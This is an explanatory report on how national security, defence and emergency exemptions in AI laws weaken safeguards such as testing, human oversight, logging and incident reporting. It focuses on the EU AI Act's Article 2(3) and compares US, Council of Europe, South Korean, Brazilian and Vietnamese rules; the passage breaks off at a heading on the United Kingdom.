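# How national security and emergency exemptions in AI rules affect safety safeguards

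## What the exemptions are and why governments want them

Laws and policies on artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly require the people who build and use it to test a system before relying on it, keep a person in charge of it, record what it does and report serious harm. These duties are safeguards, as are bans on particular uses. An exemption is any rule that lifts a safeguard for a particular body, purpose or situation. Most AI laws exempt military, defence and intelligence uses, and many let officials skip or postpone safeguards in an emergency. The exempt uses include some where mistakes do the most harm, such as picking targets or tracking individuals.

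### What safeguards do

The *EU AI Act* (2024), a general law on AI for all European Union member states, classifies police face-matching systems, for example, as high-risk and attaches four duties to them that are relevant here.

- Testing. The provider must measure the system's performance before selling it, against thresholds fixed in advance. If the limit is one false match per 100,000 faces and the trial produces ten, the system is not ready.
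- Human oversight. Staff must be able to overrule the system or halt it with a stop button. As a rule nobody may act on a match until two trained people have separately confirmed it, although a member state may drop that double check for police, border and asylum work if its law treats the check as disproportionate.
- Record-keeping. The system logs when each use began and ended, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. If police arrest the wrong man, a court can find out who confirmed the match.
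- Incident reporting. Providers need a procedure for reporting serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of fundamental rights. A report on one wrongful arrest can warn every other force that runs the same software.

These high-risk duties do not yet apply because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). European Union legislators blamed delays in technical standards and in member states' preparations.

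The United States has no equivalent general law, but it has rules for the government's own use of AI. The main set is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The memorandum requires testing, monitoring and human oversight wherever an AI output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An agency that cannot comply must stop using the system.

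### Six ways to lift a safeguard

The table's examples come from those two documents and two more American ones. The first, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), sets AI policy for the security agencies. The second is the January AI strategy from the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense.

| Type | How it works | Example |
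|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | The law does not apply to the purpose at all | The EU AI Act leaves out AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes |
| Internal rules in place of law | Agencies follow rules that the executive writes and can rewrite | NSPM-11 tells US security agencies to review their own AI guidance every year |
| Waiver | An official lifts a safeguard in one case or for a set time | A US agency's chief AI officer lets one system skip a test that would hold up critical operations |
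| After-the-fact approval | Officials act first and seek permission later | European police start live facial recognition in an urgent case and request authorisation within 24 hours |
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot see the use, or the check on it | The US Department of Defense and intelligence agencies stay out of the public inventory of federal AI uses |
| Pressure on suppliers | The government makes a company drop limits of its own | Pentagon contracts must allow "any lawful use" of the AI they buy |

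The types of exemption differ greatly in how much they leave for an inspector to review. Someone has to sign a waiver and give a reason for it, so an inspector can later ask whether the reason was good. A scope exclusion requires no decision in the individual case, so there may be nothing to inspect. Pressure on suppliers differs from the other types because it targets a company's usage policy, which no legislature enacted. The types can also be combined. For example, an agency can be exempt from a law, follow its own rules and classify them.

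Exemptions also differ in when they apply. Standing exemptions, such as the EU AI Act's exclusion of defence, apply in both peace and war and have no set end. Others need a trigger. Under the same Act, a member state's authorities may allow a high-risk system into use before its assessment is finished, for "exceptional reasons of public security" or to protect life, health, the environment or key infrastructure. This permission is meant to last only for a limited period while the assessment continues.

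Some policies blur the line between national security and emergency exemptions. In a memorandum, the Department of War told its staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum uses the language of an emergency but specifies no event that would end the emergency.

### Four labels that decide which rules apply

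Much depends on what officials call a task. Imagine one camera system with face-matching software at a large railway station, and four users of it under EU law:

- An army unit guards a troop transport. This is defence, and the AI Act does not apply.
- An intelligence service follows a network that plans to overthrow the government. This is national security, and again the Act does not apply.
- Police watch for violence around a football match. This is public security, which the Act treats as part of law enforcement, so the Act applies.
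- Police look for an armed robber. This is law enforcement in the ordinary sense. The Act applies, with a ban on live identification and a short list of exceptions to it.

The first label, military and defence, is fairly stable, although the ECNL (2022), a European group that works on the law of civil society, noted that the EU treaties use "military" and "defence" as if they could mean different things. National security is much harder to distinguish from public security. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Vogiatzoglou, 2024) describes how the EU's Court of Justice has tried to do so. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 ruling on communications data, the court tied national security to the essential functions of the state and to activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism. EU law describes public security in much the same terms, as protection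 against a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. The court's view is that a threat to national security is graver and more specific than the general, permanent risk of disorder or serious crime.

That test may work for a judge looking back at a particular threat, but it is of little use to a company deciding which rules its product must meet, because nobody knows at that point what threats the buyer will face. Terrorism is the clearest example of the overlap. The court names it as a typical danger to national security, while the AI Act lists a foreseeable terrorist attack among the grounds on which *police* may use live facial recognition. The same plot can fall inside or outside the Act, depending largely on which agency takes the case and what it calls its work. Agencies also collaborate, as Vogiatzoglou pointed out, which makes their work even harder to classify.

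American exemptions depend on both the kind of system and the agency using it. OMB's memorandum does not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, which is a government information system used for intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. Intelligence agencies also need not follow the minimum practices for high-impact AI in their other systems, though OMB encourages them to.

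### The reasons governments give

Recent American documents put speed first. The Department of War wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and its memorandum states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth classed obstacles in testing and evaluation as "operational risks". This position has some merit. An army whose enemy changes its jamming methods every few weeks may lose more soldiers waiting for a thorough test than to a flawed update. But the unclassified memorandum gives no figures for either risk, and it applies the same judgement to office software as to weapons, where the balance could easily differ.

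A second reason is secrecy. Adversaries could learn from public test results where a system fails, and suspects could learn from a public register of uses what to avoid. EU legislators had this partly in mind when they cited the "operational needs" of national security work in *Recital 24* of the EU AI Act, which explains the exclusion. Secrecy is a good reason not to publish this information, but a weaker reason to drop the safeguards themselves, because cleared staff can test a system, log its use and investigate its failures in secret. The AI Act takes this approach with police, who must notify regulators each time they use live facial recognition but leave sensitive operational data out of the notice.

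European governments also appeal to sovereignty. Under the EU's founding treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state, and Recital 24 of the AI Act relies on that clause. This argument concerns who may write the rules, and it cannot justify having no safeguards, because each member state remains free to impose the same ones on its own security services.

The recital adds that public international law is the "more appropriate legal framework" for military uses, especially those involving lethal force. The ECNL found the same reasoning in an earlier compromise text from Slovenia's presidency of the EU Council. The relevant branch of international law, the law of armed conflict, requires forces to distinguish fighters from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Those duties suit a targeting system much better than rules written for consumer products and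 public services do. They are less suited to screening recruits or predicting which staff will leave, but the exclusion also covers AI the army uses for those tasks.

Governments also want exemptions because a country that accepts limits may fall behind a rival that accepts none. The White House justified faster adoption partly by pointing to competitors who use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". The risk of falling behind depends on the safeguard. Waiting for a judge's permission takes time. Testing is often worth the delay because a weapon that fails unpredictably endangers its own side, and the White House kept testing among its requirements.

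Finally, officials argue that other rules still cover exempt systems. When commenters asked OMB (2024) to narrow the exemption for national security systems, it replied that federal law limits which systems qualify and that other statutes and directives already impose governance requirements and strict cybersecurity controls on them. This is probably the most important of the government's arguments, because it can be checked. Its weakness is that the other rules can change. In 2025 OMB cited the Pentagon's responsible-AI strategy as one of the policies that fill the gap, and nine months later the Department of War ordered that all its AI guidance be aligned with a strategy centered on speed.

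### What critics fear

The most direct worry is that exempt systems may be untested. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026), which collects the views of several European specialists, reports that developers may train military AI on classified or skewed data that civilian rules would not accept. A purely military system also never goes through the Act's conformity assessment, in which a provider shows that a high-risk system meets the requirements. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify disputed that military AI is unregulated, because defence buyers impose procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and one approval soon goes out of date. Both can be right, since defence standards may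 establish that a system works for its mission without covering how it affects the people it monitors.

Other critics stress uses of AI that outsiders cannot see. For *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, the campaign group Privacy International had to piece together how British intelligence services use AI from leaks, procurement notices and official speeches. It concluded that the services probably use AI to map relationships, track and predict movements and identify targets, "almost entirely in secret". In a companion report, the group found that the services can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The evidence does not establish that the services misuse AI, but outsiders have no way to rule it out.

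A third fear is that military AI will spread into civilian life. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that tools built to detect terrorists routinely end up monitoring street protests. The AI Act applies once a military system is used for a civilian task, but Ajanovic argued that by then regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers gathered data or what they assumed. Such spread is commercially plausible because firms such as Hensoldt and Indra take part in EU-funded defence AI projects and also make dual-use systems, which serve both military and civilian customers. There is less evidence that technology from those projects has actually reached civilian use. Hensoldt said its mission computers and military sensors have not been used for civilian purposes.

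Civil society groups also fear, as Vogiatzoglou reported, that governments will invoke national security for matters such as border management. The lack of a common definition across member states makes that easier. Those who benefit from exemptions also help to write them. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document in which an informal group of senior European police officers took credit for "important changes" in the member states' negotiating position on the AI Act, including exceptions for law enforcement. Police lobbying is legal, and officers know their own work, but their influence means that an exemption in law is weak evidence that anyone independent found it necessary.

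Few of these critics want armies to follow the same rules as hospitals, and few governments say that their security services should answer to nobody. They disagree about the details of particular exemptions. Three questions apply to any exemption. The first is how much it lifts, from one test for one system to every duty in the law. The second is what checks remain, such as internal rules, courts, legislators and inspectors. The third is whether the safeguard returns once the reason for lifting it has gone, or whether a ratchet effect lets powers gained in a crisis outlast it.

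## How the EU AI Act excludes defence and national security

No duty in the EU AI Act, including its bans, applies to a system that falls under the Act's scope exclusion. The effect of the exclusion depends on what the Act requires for other systems and when those requirements take effect.

### What the Act requires and when

The Act has three main parts. The first bans a short list of uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions. It also bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. The second part allows high-risk systems but sets requirements such as testing and human oversight. These systems include safety components of regulated products and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment, credit assessment and policing. The third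 part covers general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products. Companies that make the most advanced ones must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and assess and reduce the wider risks those models create.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) rewrote much of the timetable. The main dates are now these:

| Date | What applies |
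|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties on the most advanced models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk purposes, including policing |
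| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

For now, the exclusion exempts armies from less than it seems to, because police forces do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet either. The main difference is that the Act's bans apply to the police but not to armies. The gap will widen in December 2027, when the high-risk duties start to apply to police forces.

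### Reading Article 2(3)

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the Omnibus did not change this paragraph.

The phrase "where and in so far" ties the exclusion to a particular sale or use, so no product is permanently classed as military. The purpose counts when a supplier first offers the system on the EU market, when an organisation receives it for first use or starts using one it built itself, and during any later use. The exclusion also covers use "with or without modification", so a defence ministry can buy a civilian product, use it unchanged and still be exempt.

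The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion, but it mostly constrains suppliers. Under Recital 24, a company that offers a system for both an excluded purpose and an ordinary one must make it comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a firm that markets facial recognition for both law enforcement and national security. Under the same recital, the security customer remains free to use the same system for excluded purposes. An intelligence service that buys the facial recognition system therefore gets software that can log every search, but the Act does not oblige the service to keep the logs.

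Suppliers have to decide at the time of sale whether the exclusion covers their system. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, a paper on the early drafts, argued that nobody can decide this in advance, because developers do not build one tool for a drug investigation and another for a bomb threat. Its example was Pegasus, phone spyware nominally meant for national security that police also used and abused. The final wording partly meets this objection by making the exclusion depend on each later use as well as the original sale.

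How a supplier describes its product also matters. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) judge a system's purpose from its manuals, contracts and advertising taken together. Ruling out a high-risk use in the terms of service does not help if the rest of the material promotes that use. These guidelines were written for classifying high-risk systems, but if regulators apply the same approach to defence, a "military use only" label will not protect a firm whose brochure shows the product monitoring a shopping street. A firm that breaches the Act's bans could be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

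The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it can cover private companies and doesn't always cover armies. If an intelligence agency hires a private company to run live facial recognition for it, the European Commission regards the company's work as outside the Act. The Act does apply to an army that uses AI to help the police control a crowd. It also applies when an army uses AI to bring relief to a flooded town, because Recital 24 counts humanitarian work among the purposes the Act covers. The EU's own security agencies, such as Europol (police) and Frontex (borders), are covered too.

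One of two further clauses in Article 2(3) concerns competence, or who has the legal power to regulate a matter. Under it, the Act does not apply to areas outside EU law and does not affect member states' competences on national security, whatever body they entrust with the work. Because the word "exclusively" does not appear in this clause, a government could try to invoke the clause for a system with mixed purposes. That argument is limited by rulings, cited in the Commission's guidelines, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security.

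The other clause deals with systems that operate abroad. The Act normally applies to a foreign company if people in the EU use its system's output, but not if they use that output exclusively for defence or national security. A European intelligence service can therefore buy a list of suspects produced by an overseas contractor's system, and neither has any duty under the Act.

### How the exclusion grew

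The exclusion in the Commission's proposal of April 2021 was much narrower, covering only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". A recital linked this to the EU's common foreign and security policy. The proposal did not mention national security. Slovenia, which chaired the negotiations among member states in the second half of that year, added the national security exclusion in a compromise text.

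Vogiatzoglou traced the final wording, including its reference to private entities, almost word for word to a 2021 draft of another EU law, the ePrivacy Regulation on confidential communications. In that draft, member states had tried to exempt both public and private bodies after the Court of Justice ruled against them on data retention in 2020.

ECNL, together with groups such as Access Now and AlgorithmWatch, proposed alternative text that would have limited the military exclusion to operations under the EU's foreign and security policy, and allowed national security exemptions only where strictly necessary and proportionate. They pointed out that the Act's requirements are basic and mostly ensure that a system is accurate, secure and works as specified. An intelligence service would presumably want the same from its own tools. This is a good argument for the testing duties but a weaker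 one for the bans, which forbid some uses however well the system works.

Governments, however, wanted defence and national security excluded. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. On 18 November 2022, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". The ambassadors agreed their position the same day, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December. It exempted military, defence and national security uses, which reflected the wishes of a number of member states, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Eight other governments, including Italy's, Sweden's and Hungary's, backed France's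 position at a later meeting.

The European Parliament resisted the exclusion but lost. "This battle was one of the toughest", a source on its side told Maggiore and colleagues. The final talks began on 6 December 2023 and lasted a day and a half. According to an official who was there, the negotiators only turned to the bans at six in the morning, after a night of bargaining. The published Act kept the word "exclusively" from the 2021 proposal but extended the exclusion to national security, private operators and foreign systems.

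The minutes are strong evidence of what governments asked for, but the journalists' account of the result is less certain. They wrote that police with national security concerns could now freely use AI surveillance on climate demonstrations. Two weeks later, the Commission interpreted the exclusion more narrowly in its guidelines. Under them, the Act covers police who use AI to prevent crime or protect public security, which describes most policing of protests. However, if a government relabels such work as national security, the Act has no procedure for checking the label before the surveillance begins.

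### One system, three users

Suppose a firm builds software that counts people in camera footage, flags sudden movements and matches faces against a watch list. An army buys it to guard its bases and later lends it to the police for a weekend festival. The firm then sells the same product to a city.

| Step | Does the Act apply? | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| The army uses it to guard bases | No | Nobody |
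| The police borrow it for a festival | Yes, even for one weekend | The police |
| The firm sells it to a city | Yes | The firm as provider, the city as deployer (the Act's word for a professional user) |
| The army keeps using its own copy | No | Nobody, for that use |

Lending the military system to the police is the most awkward step. Recital 24 makes whoever uses a military system for another purpose responsible for its compliance with the Act, and the European Commission adds that they must check compliance before they start. At the moment, the main obstacle for the police is the ban on live facial recognition. They could use the system's face matching only if they met one of the ban's exceptions, but using it to count people would raise few problems under the Act.

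Once the high-risk duties apply, the police will probably also take on the duties of a provider, because these fall on anyone who changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk. They would then have to document how the firm trained and tested the software, although the Act never required the firm or the army to produce such records, and some of the information may be classified. It is also unclear whether the army's earlier purchase makes this an "older" system. If it does, the police might have until August 2030 to comply. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibility passes along the supply chain, which may settle some of these questions.

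Regulators might also never hear of the loan. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track AI systems from projects under the European Defence Fund, the EU's military research programme, after the projects end. National regulators enforce the Act, but they would need someone to tell them that the software had been lent. Constantino and van der Linden (2025) also asked, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, what guarantees there are that anyone who repurposes a military system will meet the requirements.

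The sale to the city is simpler. The firm is offering the system for civilian use, so it must put it through a conformity assessment and attach the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU rules. If a reseller puts its own brand on the system, the reseller takes over the provider's duties unless a contract allocates them differently. The city has the duties of a user. The ban on live facial recognition would apply if the city ran the cameras on behalf of the police. If it ran them for its own purposes, such as preventing a crush at a market, it would still have to satisfy the high-risk rules and data protection law.

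After the sale, the firm has to choose between one compliant product for all its customers and a separate version for the army. In December 2024, Vogiatzoglou expected that separate versions would often be unprofitable. If she is right, many armies and intelligence services will end up with compliant software anyway, and she suggested that the exclusion might serve "more as a power play" than as something governments use in practice. The EU's defence commissioner has since described Europe as "radically increasing" its defence investment, and a larger military market makes military-only products more attractive. Her prediction is more likely to hold for office software and translation tools than for targeting systems.

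### When the public and a defence ministry share a model

General-purpose models raise a different problem because the Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained core, such as a large language model, and a system is the working product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that summarises intelligence reports.

Article 2(3) excludes only AI *systems*. The neighbouring exclusions for scientific research name "AI systems or AI models", which suggests that the legislators left models out of Article 2(3) deliberately. On a plain reading, a company that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry keeps all its duties for that model. It must still document the model and, if the model is among the most advanced, assess and reduce its risks. If the ministry builds a target-selection tool on top of the model, that tool falls outside the Act.

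This arrangement gives the ministry some indirect protection, because the company has done risk work on the underlying model. The protection does not extend to how the ministry uses the model. A model can pass every test for public release and still be bad at distinguishing a farm vehicle from a military one. The ministry also has no duty under the Act to report failures, so the company may never learn about them.

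It is less clear whether the duties apply to a model that a company trains or adapts for one ministry alone. The exclusion does not mention models, which suggests that the duties remain if the company puts the model on the EU market. But the government could reply that regulating such a model would interfere with its competence over national security, and the separate clause on that competence is not limited to systems. The wording supports either reading. The question matters most for versions from which the company has removed ordinary restrictions at the ministry's request, because people can learn least about those versions from the public release.

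### Whether the Court's rulings reach the Act

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice decided two cases on how far national security exempts a matter from EU law. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) concerned British rules under which telecoms companies handed communications data in bulk to the security and intelligence agencies. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18 and joined cases) concerned French and Belgian rules that made companies store customer data. Several governments argued that the EU's privacy rules could not apply, because the founding treaty leaves national security to the member states.

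The Court rejected this. The ePrivacy Directive, the privacy law in question, did exclude the state's own security activities, but it regulates what telecoms companies do when they store or hand over data on government orders. In the Court's view, the fact that a state acts to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The Court then examined whether the measures were compatible with fundamental rights. States may still order companies to keep data generally for a limited time if they face a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable.

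The AI Act exempts private companies when they work for an intelligence service, which seems to be what the Court had refused to allow. Vogiatzoglou therefore argued that the exclusion conflicts with the Court's case law, which in her view is part of the EU's primary law and so ranks above the Act. Statewatch also sees a conflict. A lawyer for the centre-right EPP group in the European Parliament told Maggiore and colleagues that the article goes "against fundamental rights, against European law".

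Constantino and van der Linden drew a more cautious conclusion from *La Quadrature du Net*, arguing that the treaty did not *require* legislators to exempt national security from the Act. On this view, the exclusion was a mistaken political choice but not necessarily an unlawful one.

The disagreement is about what the Court was interpreting. If it was setting a general limit on the treaty's reservation for national security, no EU law can widen that reservation, and the AI Act is open to challenge. If it was interpreting the scope of one directive, the rulings are less relevant. In 2020 governments were trying to escape duties that EU legislators had imposed on telecoms companies. In the AI Act, legislators chose not to impose any duties on the uses it excludes, and the EU does not normally break its own treaties by leaving something unregulated.

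Under this second reading, the Court would be unlikely to strike the exclusion down, but the rulings could still narrow it. The Court has long interpreted security exceptions strictly, so it might require a government to show that a threat really concerns national security, or hold that a system is not "exclusively" for that purpose if police can also search it. Either decision would narrow the exclusion for borderline uses, which make up most of the disputed ones.

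The Commission's position falls between the two camps. Its 2025 guidelines quote both rulings and set out a purpose test under which the Act still covers ordinary policing. But they also exclude a private operator working for an intelligence agency, which is hard to reconcile with Vogiatzoglou's reading. The guidelines are not binding. Only the Court can settle the matter, and it does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) yet.

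A test case could come from a country like Hungary, which in 2025 banned Pride events and allowed facial recognition against people who took part. Civil society groups asked the Commission to open proceedings for breach of the AI Act. When Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* described the dispute, Hungary had not invoked national security, but the article warned that Hungary easily could. Regulators have been slow to act even where no exclusion applies. A year after the Act's prohibitions took effect, no authority had announced any enforcement action, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

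### The law that still applies

A system outside the AI Act is still subject to other law:

- Data protection. The EU's general data protection law and its directive for police both have national security exclusions of their own, but the 2020 rulings limit these to purely governmental activity. If an intelligence service analyses data that a phone company or a police force collected, Vogiatzoglou argues, EU data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights apply.
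- Human rights treaties. All member states are bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not exclude national security from its scope, and by the United Nations covenant on civil and political rights.
- The law of armed conflict. This includes the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their later protocols.
- National law. Constitutions apply to security services, and some countries have detailed statutes as well. The Dutch intelligence law of 2017 requires accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models.

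These laws vary widely in how well they replace the Act, and the Dutch statute comes closest. Constantino and van der Linden compared it with the Act's articles on human oversight and accuracy, and thought one could argue that the Netherlands needs no further rules. But they chose the Netherlands because they know its law best, and they worried about states whose intelligence services have a questionable record. The law of armed conflict has strict rules but weak enforcement. International tribunals act years after the event, if at all.

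The largest gap is in the safeguards that apply before anyone uses a system. Constantino and van der Linden imagined an AI tool that searches public sources for an intelligence service and flags the wrong person. Officers obtain a warrant, put the person under surveillance and build a profile, and in the worst case prosecutors bring charges. A judge might discover the error at the warrant stage or at trial. If the tool were a high-risk system under the Act, its maker would have to measure how often it makes such errors before selling it.

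Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that the exemptions would have little practical effect, because an exception in the AI Act does not make a use legal and many national and constitutional laws protect the same rights. But Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches legal and ethical issues of AI at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, said that such laws mostly apply after a violation. She added that the people affected are often vulnerable and may be unable to complain or may not trust anyone to take a complaint seriously. Secret uses also rarely draw complaints, because the people affected do not know the system exists.

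## How other countries and treaties draw the line

Most AI laws outside the EU also exclude defence, but they differ in how much else they exclude. How much protection an exclusion removes depends on which purposes it covers, who decides that a use qualifies, whether a system with mixed uses stays under the law, and what duty remains for an excluded use. The EU's exclusion covers defence and national security, but only when a system serves those purposes exclusively.

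### The Council of Europe's two exclusions

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. States that join must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their duties include having suitable rules on transparency and oversight and making someone accountable for harm.

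The convention treats national security and defence differently. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, so each state can decide whether to apply it to its intelligence services. This exemption comes "with the understanding that" the activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. Article 3(4) excludes defence without that condition: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

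According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters took the treaty's wording on defence from the organisation's founding statute, which excludes defence from its work. A treaty negotiated there was therefore unlikely to regulate armies. The *Explanatory Report* adds that other international law still applies to military AI.

An intelligence service that uses AI to search phone records for possible terrorists is exempt from the convention only if the search has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate, as human rights law requires. The convention does not apply if an army uses the same software to choose targets.

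Still, the condition on national security adds little, because human rights treaties already bind the states that have joined them. The exemption frees the intelligence service only from the part of the convention written for AI, such as the rules on transparency and accountability. The reference to democratic institutions may add something, because a government that used AI to profile opposition politicians in the name of national security would struggle to meet the condition, even if its own law allowed the profiling.

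Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls Article 3(2) a "blanket exemption". It misquotes the clause as covering "national interests", a far broader term than the treaty's "national security interests", but the criticism is partly justified. The convention does not define national security or name anyone to check a government's claim. It also requires only that an activity be "related to" national security, whereas the EU requires national security to be the exclusive purpose.

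The Explanatory Report narrows the exemption somewhat. Dual-use systems stay under the convention insofar as their intended uses are unrelated to national security. Regular police work, including work against threats to public security, also stays under it, but only as long as the state's national security interests are not involved. Each government judges when its own interests are involved, so this condition undoes much of the narrowing. The report also guides interpretation only and does not bind the parties.

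A separate exclusion covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. A university that tests face matching on a real crowd would probably have to follow the convention, but an intelligence service running the same trial could rely on the national security exemption.

The convention does not bind anyone yet. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states (Wahl, 2025, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member state, had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, so at least four more ratifications are needed.

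Ratifying the convention will not bring national security under the EU's own AI rules either. According to a legal text on EU Monitor, the EU will implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, and both the convention and the Act exclude national security.

States have so far relied on voluntary commitments for military AI. The main American-led one, the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, calls on states to review the legality of military AI, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their life cycles and keep the ability to switch them off. These measures resemble the safeguards in civilian laws, but the declaration is not legally binding.

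### South Korea's list of excluded tasks

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act excludes AI for national defence and national security, but the decree specifies which tasks the exclusion covers. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) specified them in its second article.

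A list of excluded tasks improves on the EU's approach because a supplier can check its product against the list before selling it, and a critic can object to a particular entry. However, South Korea's government writes the list and can change it without a vote in parliament. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reported that the government approved a revised decree less than six months after the first one took effect. The reported changes concerned matters such as public procurement and support for start-ups, but the government could extend the list of excluded tasks in the same way.

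How the Act treats mixed uses is less clear, because English versions of the exclusion differ. The ministry's translated release refers to AI "used solely" for defence or national security, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* describes it the same way. Chambers' *A New Era for AI*, a legal guide, has "developed *and* used exclusively", while a summary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, has "developed *or* used solely". The Korean text joins the two verbs with a dot, which can mean either "and" or "or".

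The choice of word would change the result in ordinary cases:

- An army buys a commercial translation program. With "and", the program stays under the Act, because its maker developed it for everyone. With "or", the army's use could be exempt.
- Police borrow software that a firm developed only for the army. With "and", the Act covers the software once the police use it. With "or", it could remain exempt because of its origin.

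The "and" reading fits the ministry's stated aim of excluding only AI used *solely* for these purposes, and it would protect people better. Under the "or" reading, Korea's exclusion would be broader than the EU's, which does not apply when a military system is used for police work.

The Act does cover ordinary police use of AI. *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines "high-impact AI" to include AI that analyses faces, fingerprints and other biometric data for criminal investigations or arrests. The definition also includes AI used in government decisions that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service. Operators of such systems must manage risks, protect users, name a supervisor and keep records for five years.

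Excluded systems are exempt from those duties, but the exclusion removes less protection than it does in the EU, because the Act contains no bans from which an intelligence service could be exempted. Two digital rights groups, APC and Jinbonet (2025), criticised both the lack of bans and the exemption for defence and national security. The ministry also planned to wait at least a year before imposing fines, so even companies covered by the Act face little immediate pressure.

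Five days after South Korea's Basic Act took effect, 33 legislators from the ruling party and the largest opposition party proposed a separate law on defence AI, according to MLex's *Law to govern AI in defense sector proposed in South Korea* (2026). They argued that because the Act excludes defence, there is no separate legal basis for systematically regulating how defence AI is developed, operated and kept safe. These legislators found the existing rules inadequate, whereas governments often defend such exclusions by pointing to other rules that cover the same systems. The bill also aims to promote defence AI, so it would not necessarily be strict.

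### Brazil and Vietnam

Brazil's Senate passed AI bill 2338/2023 in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house. The Senate's version excludes systems used solely for national defence, but not those used for national security or public security, so intelligence work would be exempt only if it counted as defence.

The Senate dealt with police work through specific exceptions rather than a scope exclusion. Its text bans real-time remote biometric identification in public places but allows it for purposes such as finding missing people and recapturing fugitives. This is more protective than a scope exclusion because the bill's other duties still apply when police use an exception. However, the bill does not assign anyone to confirm that a use is really for defence, so the armed forces would presumably decide this themselves.

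Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026. The law excludes AI activities that serve only defence, security or government cryptography. The word "only" should keep activities with mixed uses under the law. But the exclusion refers to security in general, and the Ministry of Public Security runs both the police and much of the country's intelligence work. Where the same officials do both jobs, it is difficult for an outsider to show that a system has a policing purpose as well as a security one.

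### Certificates in the United Kingdom

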